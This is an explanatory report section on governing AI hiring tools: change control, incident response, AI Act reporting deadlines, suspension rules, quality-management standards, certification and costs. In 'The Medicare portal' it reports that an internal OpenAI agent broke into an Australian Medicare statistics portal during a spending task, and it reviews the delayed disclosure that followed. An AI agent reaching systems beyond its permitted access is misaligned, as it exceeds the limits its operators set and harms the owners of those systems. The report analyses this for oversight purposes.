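Neither check finds a fault that a tool has had from the start. If the tool marked people down for career breaks when it was approved and still does so to the same extent, there is no change for the checks to detect.

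### Controlling changes

Under change control, nobody alters the system or its use until someone has decided what needs retesting. The employer could sort changes like this:

| Change | What happens first |
|---|---|
| New wording in the rejection email | Record it |
| New cut-off | Re-estimate wrong rejections; the owner approves |
| New version from the vendor, or new instructions for a language model | Test on old applications, then run alongside the old version |
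| New tool for an agent, new type of job, new group of applicants | Reopen the risk assessment |

To test a new version, the employer needs a set of old applications that recruiters have already judged, say 500 suitable and 500 unsuitable. It has to compare the two versions' decisions person by person, because they can make the same number of errors but reject different people. Suppose each version wrongly rejects 27 of the 500 suitable applicants. A manager who compares only the totals will approve the update, even though the new version rejects 12 suitable applicants whom the current version passes, ten of them with foreign degrees.

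Next, both versions score live applications for two weeks, about 385 in total, while only the old version affects decisions. If the versions disagree on 5% of these, recruiters have 19 applications to read, which takes less than two hours. They should also add recent applications to the test set every few months, or it will no longer represent the people who apply.

The employer also needs to be able to return to an earlier version of the system. The old versions that the vendor keeps for reruns should be available for live use too, and someone should try switching to one once before it is urgent. Some vendors run a single version for all their customers and can't offer this, so those customers can only go back to reading applications themselves.

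### Handling an incident

Suppose an employer skipped these tests. Three weeks after an update, a recruiter notices that nobody with a foreign degree has reached a shortlist.

1. **Detect.** She tells the compliance manager the same day, without having to prove anything first.
2. **Contain.** The employer stops sending automated rejections, and recruiters read new applications themselves.
3. **Preserve records.** Someone copies the logs, settings and version details, and suspends routine deletion.
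4. **Notify.** The compliance manager tells the vendor, whose other customers may have the same fault, and any authority that the law requires.
5. **Find the cause.** The vendor reruns a rejected application with only the university changed. The score jumps, because the update treats universities it doesn't recognise as no degree at all.
6. **Repair.** The employer returns to the old version and tests the vendor's correction before accepting it.
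7. **Tell those affected.** Recruiters re-read the roughly 350 rejections from those three weeks, which takes 29 hours, and contact everyone whom the tool wrongly rejected.

A quick repair can destroy evidence of what went wrong. Under the AI Act, a provider investigating a serious incident must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Suspending use is usually a better first step than a quick repair because it leaves the system unchanged.

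### Who must report, and how fast

The European Commission's *Article 26* lists the deployer's duties. The deployer must monitor a high-risk system according to the instructions for use. If it has reason to think that following those instructions may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend use. If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

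A single wrong rejection is probably not a serious incident. The Act's definition covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights. Three weeks of rejecting people with foreign degrees might count as ethnic discrimination and so fall into the last category. The European Commission's draft guidance from September 2025, reposted as *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), lists misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy as examples of incidents or malfunctions. It also covers indirect causes, so an employer probably couldn't dismiss the matter just because a recruiter had confirmed the rejections.

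The provider then reports under Article 73. Two American states have set deadlines of their own for developers of the most advanced AI models:

| Law | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 (for hiring tools, with the high-risk rules in December 2027) | Provider of a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
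| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Large frontier developers | 72 hours |
| California's SB 53 (since January 2026) | Frontier developers | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

These are maximum periods. Under *Article 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), a European provider must report as soon as it establishes a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident. It may send an incomplete report first, which weakens the objection that short deadlines produce empty reports. The period can also start when the deployer becomes aware of the incident, so an employer that takes two weeks to tell its vendor may leave the vendor one day to report.

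The American laws concern severe incidents at the developers, so the employer would have nothing to report under them. All these deadlines also depend on somebody noticing the incident.

### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, working on a task about medical spending, broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

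OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days later, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. Another 29 days passed before it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September. The email went to an address where members of the public can report security weaknesses. Staff checked that inbox once a day and saw the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. The Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator heard about the breach nine days after the email.

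A 72-hour deadline counted from 12 August would have expired on 15 August, and a 15-day deadline on 27 August. But a deadline that starts on discovery wouldn't have shortened the first 54 days, and a duty to report to officials in New York or California wouldn't have led anyone to contact Services Australia.

OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have handled its response better. According to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026), OpenAI said the model was for internal use only and lacked the safeguards of its public products. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

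The official review, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, found the timeliness and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also criticised the government's own arrangements. Agencies had tested their procedures for malicious attacks, but these weren't designed for an incident like this one. Officials were unsure how novel the incident was, so they didn't consider its wider consequences early.

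The review recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with time limits. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government accepted all 18 recommendations in November and plans a regulator that could penalise companies for not reporting cybersecurity incidents "rapidly". The law will need to replace "rapidly" with a deadline in hours or days.

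An employer can easily keep incident messages from sitting unread in an inbox. It can exchange telephone numbers with its vendor, make sure that someone answers calls at weekends, and ring once a year to check.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

During an incident, the head of recruitment will have vacancies to fill and reasons to wait for one more week of data. The employer should therefore write down the conditions for suspension when it approves the tool. For example, it could stop using the tool if:

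- the estimate of wrong rejections rises above 250 a year
- a group's pass rate halves within a month and nobody can explain why
- the vendor changes the version without notice
- the logs stop recording decisions

The organisation also has to decide who may act on them. Any recruiter could hold rejection emails for a day. The compliance manager could suspend the tool without asking the head of recruitment, and only the operations director could restart it, after seeing new test results.

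This makes stopping easier than restarting, and staff will sometimes stop the tool when nothing is wrong. Losing it for a day does this employer little harm, because about 40 applications arrive each working day and recruiters can read them all in just over three hours. A hospital or benefits agency faces a harder choice, since stopping its system may delay treatment or payments. It may need to suspend only the harmful part, such as automatic refusals, and let approvals continue.

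These measures only work if the employer has a fallback. Recruiters spend 333 hours a year reading applications with the tool and would need 833 without it, or about 42 more hours a month. If the employer has cut the posts that the tool made unnecessary, it will probably keep using a tool it no longer trusts. As a fallback, it could train staff from other departments to help, or arrange to extend closing dates.

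The employer should also have recruiters practise working without the tool. If they do this for one week a year, they read about 190 applications in 16 hours and stay skilled at judging unsorted applications. The tool can score the same applications in the background, which gives the employer a fresh sample of people the tool would have rejected.

Britain's Home Office needed a fallback in August 2020, when it withdrew a tool that had sorted visa applications into red, amber and green since 2015. A court case by the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, with the legal campaign group Foxglove, prompted the withdrawal. The Home Office didn't accept the allegations, but it stopped using the tool before the court could rule and promised to redesign it. In the meantime, staff were to sort applications by individual facts, such as previous travel, and ignore nationality.

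The campaigners had argued that the tool discriminated by nationality and reinforced its own ratings. They said that refusals raised a nationality's risk rating, officials then examined those applicants more sceptically, and the resulting refusals kept the rating high. If the campaigners were right, an official who checked the tool by comparing its red ratings with later refusals would have concluded that it was working well.

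## Quality management: keeping the controls working

Suppose the employer's compliance manager sets up the monthly re-reading of 83 rejected applications in January and leaves in May. Recruitment gets busy in June, and by September nobody has re-read a rejection for three months, though no one decided to stop the checks.

A quality management system is meant to catch this kind of lapse, and to improve the controls that turn out to be inadequate.

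### Plan, do, check, act

Most management systems follow a four-step cycle of plan, do, check and act, which the American statistician W. Edwards Deming made popular in Japanese industry after the Second World War. The employer plans by setting its limit of 250 wrong rejections a year and deciding who re-reads rejections, who hears appeals and who may stop the tool. Its staff then carry out the plan. The employer checks whether they did so and what the results were. Finally, it acts by removing the causes of failures and changing the plan.

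| Part | What the employer needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | One page, signed by the managing director, with the limit of 250 and the right to appeal | It promises "responsible AI", which nobody can check |
| Roles | A post and a deputy for every task | The only person who knew how to do it leaves |
| Competence | Reviewers who can recognise a wrong rejection | Everyone attended the training and nobody took a test |
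| Document control | One current version of each instruction | Half the recruiters follow an old version and look at the score before the CV |
| Internal audit | Someone from outside recruitment who checks whether staff follow the procedures | She reads the procedures but not the files |
| Nonconformity | A log of every failure to meet a requirement | Staff expect blame, so they report nothing |
| Corrective action | A change that removes the cause of a failure | The log says "staff reminded" every time |
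| Management review | A meeting at which senior managers look at the results and decide what to change | They "note" the report and move on |

Management review matters most for controls that cost money. A recruiter who has no time to re-read rejections, for example, needs the operations director to give her more hours. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), a draft European standard on quality management for AI providers, has a sensible agenda for the review. The inputs include complaints, audit results, the system's performance in operation, corrective actions and unfinished items from the last review. The written output must include any change in the resources needed.

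### One appeal, followed through the system

A woman applies for an office job that requires a degree. She has a French *licence*, which is roughly a bachelor's degree. The tool classes it with her driving licence, records that she has no degree and rejects her. She appeals, a reviewer reads her CV, and the employer invites her to an interview.

Quality managers call this a correction, because it repairs one case. A corrective action removes the cause so that the same thing doesn't happen to the next applicant. The steps in the draft standard, adapted from ISO/IEC 42001, work for a deployer too.

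**Deciding whether anything went wrong.** A nonconformity is a failure to meet a stated requirement. With the lower cut-off, the tool makes about 150 wrong rejections a year, and the employer's limit is 250. If that limit is the only requirement, one more wrong rejection isn't a nonconformity and the compliance manager can close the file. But if the employer has also stated that no group's error rate may be more than twice the overall rate, she has to find out how many other suitable applicants from the same group the tool wrongly rejected. The tool wrongly rejects 150 of 2,800 suitable applicants overall, or 5.4%, so the limit for any group is 10.7%.

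**Searching for other wrongly rejected applicants.** She searches last year's stored CVs for 40 foreign degree titles and finds 240 applicants, 180 of them rejected. Recruiters re-read those 180 CVs in 15 hours and judge 24 applicants suitable, including the woman who appealed. The tool had passed another 56 suitable applicants with foreign degree titles, mostly because they had added an English translation. It therefore wrongly rejected 24 of the 80 suitable applicants, or 30%. The employer contacts the other 23. Until the fault is fixed, recruiters read every application with a foreign degree title. There are about 20 a month, and reading them takes less than two hours in total.

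**Finding the cause.** The vendor reruns the applicant's CV with "bachelor's degree" in place of "licence", and the score rises from 22 to 66. The tool made the mistake because it recognises only English degree titles. This doesn't explain why the employer's own checks missed the mistake for a year.

The employer's test set had no suitable applicants with foreign degree titles. The person who built it had left out unfamiliar qualifications because recruiters couldn't judge them quickly. The monthly re-reading turned up about four of the 24 during the year, as expected, but recruiters only ticked "wrong rejection" and the form had no space for a reason. The vendor can't fix either problem.

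**Changing the system.** The employer gives the vendor 12 of the 24 applications and keeps the other 12 for testing, so that the vendor can't just adjust the software to the test cases. It also adds unsuitable applicants with foreign degrees to the test. Without them, a tool that passed every applicant with a French word on her CV would get a perfect score. The employer now requires difficult cases in its instructions for building test sets, and it adds a field for the cause to the re-reading form. Recruiters learn to look up foreign qualifications with the national information centres that European countries run for this purpose.

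The risk assessment gets a new entry with the 24 out of 80, the cause and the person responsible. The compliance manager also looks for related faults, such as foreign vocational certificates and dates written in a different order. Under the draft standard, a provider must ask whether a fault affects its other AI systems. The employer should do the same if another of its tools uses this CV reader.

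**Checking that the fix held.** About seven suitable people with foreign degree titles apply each month. If the fix had done nothing, there would still be about a one in twelve chance that the tool passed all seven, so a month without rejections is weak evidence that the fix worked. About 20 such people apply in three months. The old tool would have rejected around six of them, and the chance of its rejecting no more than one is below 1%. The compliance manager should therefore wait three months before she closes the file, although many organisations would be tempted to close it on the day the vendor announces the update.

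### What three texts demand, and of whom

| | AI Act, Article 17 | EN 18286 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law, applying with the delayed high-risk rules | Voluntary European standard | Voluntary international standard |
| For whom | Providers of high-risk systems | Providers | Any organisation that develops, supplies or uses AI |
| Aim | Compliance with the Act | Compliance with the Act | Managing AI in line with the organisation's own policy and objectives |
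| Benefit | None beyond lawfulness | Legal presumption of compliance with the matching part of the Act | A certificate, if the organisation wants one |

**Article 17** requires providers to have a documented system covering at least the thirteen aspects listed in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 17*. They include a compliance strategy, testing before, during and after development, data management, monitoring after sale, incident reporting, record-keeping and a statement of what managers and other staff are responsible for. The list doesn't include an appeal process for affected people, although the provider must have a way to handle communication with customers and "other interested parties". A deployer has no equivalent duty unless it becomes the provider.

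**EN 18286** is the finished version of the draft. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), an announcement by two of the official European standards bodies, presents it as the first standard in support of the Act. The two bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it has counted as a harmonised standard since 14 October, when the Commission's decision recognising it was published, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. If a provider follows the standard, the burden of proof now moves to the authorities, who would have to show that the provider doesn't comply, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

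The presumption covers quality management only, which is still the one subject with a harmonised standard.

The draft defines "quality" more narrowly than usual, as fulfilling regulatory requirements. ISO 9001, the general quality standard that many manufacturers use, also covers what customers expect. A vendor could therefore meet the European standard even if its tool gives employers mediocre shortlists.

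The draft does help deployers in one way. If a vendor needs its customers' help to detect failures, it must include monitoring requirements in the instructions for use where these are necessary to reduce risk. It must also collect feedback, including from affected people, so the employer in the example should have had somewhere to send its 24 CVs.

The presumption gives standards bodies considerable influence, because they decide in detail what a general legal duty requires. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) shows that outsiders still find the process too closed. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, see an important role for standards in encouraging good practice. But how many wrong rejections to accept is a question about people's rights, and engineers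 have no special authority to decide it.

**ISO/IEC 42001**, published in December 2023, is the only one of the three that an ordinary employer can use as it stands. It follows the plan-do-check-act cycle and has an annex of 38 controls, as Dhiman describes. The organisation decides which controls it needs and must justify leaving any out. It must also assess the effects of its AI systems on people. An employer can follow the standard without paying for a certificate.

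### What a certificate shows

Certifiers usually begin by reading the organisation's documents. They then visit, interview staff and check a sample of records to see whether people do what the documents describe. The organisation must fix any serious failure before it receives a certificate. According to Dhiman, certificates typically last three years, with a smaller audit every year.

At the employer, a certifier might open five appeal files, ask what happened after the appeal about the French degree, and check that the compliance manager followed up three months later. This is useful, but she probably won't re-read 1,000 rejected applications, which would be an audit of the tool itself.

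ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the certifiers, including what an audit team needs to know about AI and how long an audit should take. National accreditation bodies can check certifiers against it, so a customer who receives a certificate should ask whether its issuer was accredited. Better-qualified certifiers still examine the management system, however, rather than the AI systems themselves.

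For three reasons, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't show that an organisation complies with the AI Act:

- The EU has not recognised the standard as a harmonised one under the Act, so following it creates no presumption of compliance.
- Its subject is the organisation's processes, whereas most of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems concern a particular product. Buscemi and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify how to verify those requirements.
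- The organisation chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers. A vendor may hold one for its chatbot and none for its ranking tool.

The certificate also doesn't show that the ranking tool is safe to use. Suppose the employer had set its limit at 1,000 wrong rejections, recorded its reasons, counted 900 and discussed the figure at every management review. A certifier could find that the process was working.

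Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certification. METR's later criticism of Anthropic's risk report does not conflict with the certification, because the certifier examined how the company manages AI, while METR examined whether the company's evidence supported a claim about its models.

Certification still saves work. An annex to the European draft matches its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, and a provider with working corrective-action procedures would have to change them very little. A customer choosing between two otherwise similar vendors has a modest reason to prefer the certified one.

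### How many organisations have such systems

Estimates of how many organisations govern their AI use depend heavily on what the survey asks. The IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* surveyed more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories, and 77% said their organisation was working on AI governance. The IAPP is a professional association for privacy and AI governance, so people who answer its surveys are unusually likely to work on AI governance. "Working on" could also mean anything from holding one meeting to having a tested appeals process.

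In 2024 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority asked British financial firms about their use of AI. Okoro and Radeljić report that three-quarters of the firms were using it and that about a third of the uses involved third-party implementation. The regulators themselves reported that 84% of firms had someone accountable for their AI framework. Financial regulation already required these firms to name accountable managers, so firms without that requirement would probably answer differently.

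Australia's *Responsible AI Index 2024*, commissioned by the government's National AI Centre, found that 78% of 413 executives thought their organisation was using AI safely and responsibly, but only 29% reported practices that supported this. The index relied on the executives' own accounts of those practices.

These surveys are one to two years old, and AI use has grown since. The US federal register is more recent and includes questions about specific safeguards, but most of its answers are blank. Still, it's fairly safe to conclude that many more organisations have a policy or a responsible person than could show the results of a control.

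### What it costs

*Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe* (Andrea Renda and colleagues, 2021), written for the European Commission, estimated that a provider with no quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. A provider that already has a system for another purpose would pay less. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives a Commission estimate that complying with the Act costs an extra €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems.

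A vendor with 200 customers could recover the set-up cost by charging each of them between €965 and €1,650, while a start-up with five customers would have to charge each €38,600 to €66,000. The European Parliament and Council responded in the 2026 amendments by letting all small and medium-sized providers without partner or linked companies comply with some elements in a simplified way, which previously only the smallest firms could do. The Commission still has to specify which elements, and under the amendments the level of protection must not fall.

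The main resource a deployer spends is staff time. The figures for the last three tasks are guesses, but under any plausible guess the employer would differ greatly from a firm that uses the same tool and cut-off but gets 300 applications a year.

| Hours a year | 10,000 applications | 300 applications |
|---|---|---|
| Reading time the tool saves | 500 | 15 |
| Re-reading rejections | 83 | 15 |
| Appeals | 33 | 1 |
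| Internal audit | 24 | 8 |
| Management reviews | 20 | 4 |
| Records, training and corrective actions | 80 | 20 |
| **Saving left** | **260** | **−33** |

The employer keeps about half its saving, but the small firm loses all of its saving to the first control, because it has only 180 rejections and would need to re-read all of them to learn anything. The small firm would do better to read every application without the tool.

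Small organisations can't always easily avoid AI, since it may come built into software they need. Okoro and Radeljić note that some compliance guidance assumes access to legal, technical and assurance specialists, which a small institution may not have. The director of a firm of twelve people may be business owner, reviewer and appeal body at once. She could swap reviews with another firm, so that each checks ten of the other's rejections, with the applicants' names removed. A trade association could also maintain one test set for all its members, so that they don't each have to build their own and have more influence with the vendor.

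### Whether management systems improve results

For AI, there are case studies but hardly any evidence on outcomes. For *Operationalising AI Governance through Ethics-Based Auditing*, Jakob Mökander and Luciano Floridi (2022) spent 12 months observing the drug company AstraZeneca as it prepared for and went through an audit of its AI against ethical principles. The main difficulties also arise in other kinds of corporate governance: applying common standards across a decentralised organisation, deciding what the audit covers, getting people to change how they work and measuring actual outcomes. The study shows that such an audit is feasible in a large company, but not that it benefited anyone. Nobody seems to have compared wrong decisions at organisations with and without an AI management system.

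Older standards such as ISO 9001 have a longer record. In *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), David Levine and Michael Toffel compared companies that had adopted ISO 9001 with companies that hadn't, using a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California. The adopters were far more likely to survive, and the surviving adopters' sales, employment and wages grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs didn't. Matching can't rule out that better-run companies were more likely to adopt the standard.

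OHSAS 18001, a former standard for managing workplace safety, is a closer comparison because it aimed to prevent harm to people. *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?* (Kala Viswanathan, Matthew Johnson and Michael Toffel, 2024) found that safer American workplaces were more likely to get certified, and that certification then reduced injuries and illnesses by about a fifth. If an employer got the same effect, its wrong rejections would fall from 150 to 120.

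AI management standards may achieve less than workplace safety standards, because employers have less chance to notice errors and less financial reason to fix them. An injured worker and her colleagues know about the injury, and her employer usually pays part of the cost, whereas a wrongly rejected applicant typically doesn't know about the mistake and the employer pays nothing. Companies using ISO 9001 also learn about errors, because customers return faulty goods. In hiring, the controls described earlier, such as re-reading rejections and inviting appeals, partly make up for the lack of such feedback by revealing errors that the management system would otherwise rarely detect.

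Some organisations also get certified without changing much. Petra Christmann and Glen Taylor (2006) surveyed certified companies in China for *Firm Self-Regulation through International Certifiable Standards*. How thoroughly a company followed ISO 9000 in daily practice depended on what its customers wanted, how closely those customers monitored it and whether it expected them to punish failures. Job applicants can't monitor an employer or punish its failures in this way.

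Regulators can push organisations to keep their controls working. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied American industrial plants that had promised to police their own compliance with air pollution law. Plants were more likely to keep the promise when regulators watched them closely, and less likely to if they had a poor compliance record. It is therefore risky to rely on voluntary management systems to reform the worst employers.

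It also matters who pays the auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (Esther Duflo and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants normally chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants cut their pollution. Companies that want an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also choose and pay their certifier. AI certifiers may be more honest than the Gujarat auditors were, but nobody has run an equivalent experiment on them.

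### Paper or safety

The obvious objection to quality management is that it produces documents instead of making systems safer. Staff learn to write what auditors want to read, and they spend time on this that they would otherwise have spent finding mistakes.

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) is an extreme example. It made breast implants under a quality system that the German firm TÜV Rheinland had approved. For years it filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone and hid the evidence before the auditors' announced visits. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, by which time some 300,000 women worldwide had PIP implants. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that a certifier in this position had no general duty to make unannounced visits or test the devices, though it had to act on signs that something might be wrong. EU law on medical devices has since made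 unannounced audits compulsory.

Most organisations with a weak quality system don't commit fraud, as PIP did. But laziness can produce the same gap between documents and practice, and an announced audit of documents would miss that too.

The reply to the objection is that most of the controls need some paper. Without the stored CVs, nobody could have found the other 23 applicants with foreign degrees. Without a dated note to check again in three months, the compliance manager would probably have forgotten. The useful question is whether a document changes what anyone does next, and an outsider can get a fair idea from a few signs:

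- **The log contains failures.** At the present error rate, re-reading about 1,000 rejections a year should turn up about 25 mistakes. If the log shows none, recruiters aren't reading properly or aren't writing down what they find.
- **Corrective actions change something.** A new test set, a different cut-off or an extra reviewer is a change. "Reminded staff of the procedure" in nine entries out of ten suggests that nobody looked for causes.
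- **Records have believable dates.** Twelve monthly checks that someone entered on the same afternoon, a week before the auditor came, are worth very little.
- **Management reviews cost money.** If two years of meetings have never led to more hours, a change of vendor or a pause in using the tool, the managers are probably only receiving reports.
- **Staff can describe the procedure.** A recruiter who has actually stopped a batch of rejection emails can explain how without opening the manual.

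An organisation can fake any one of these if it knows what the auditor will look for, but a surprise test is much harder to fake. For example, the internal auditor could slip ten rejections known to be wrong into next week's re-reading pile, much as the employer tested its reviewers, and count how many the recruiters report.
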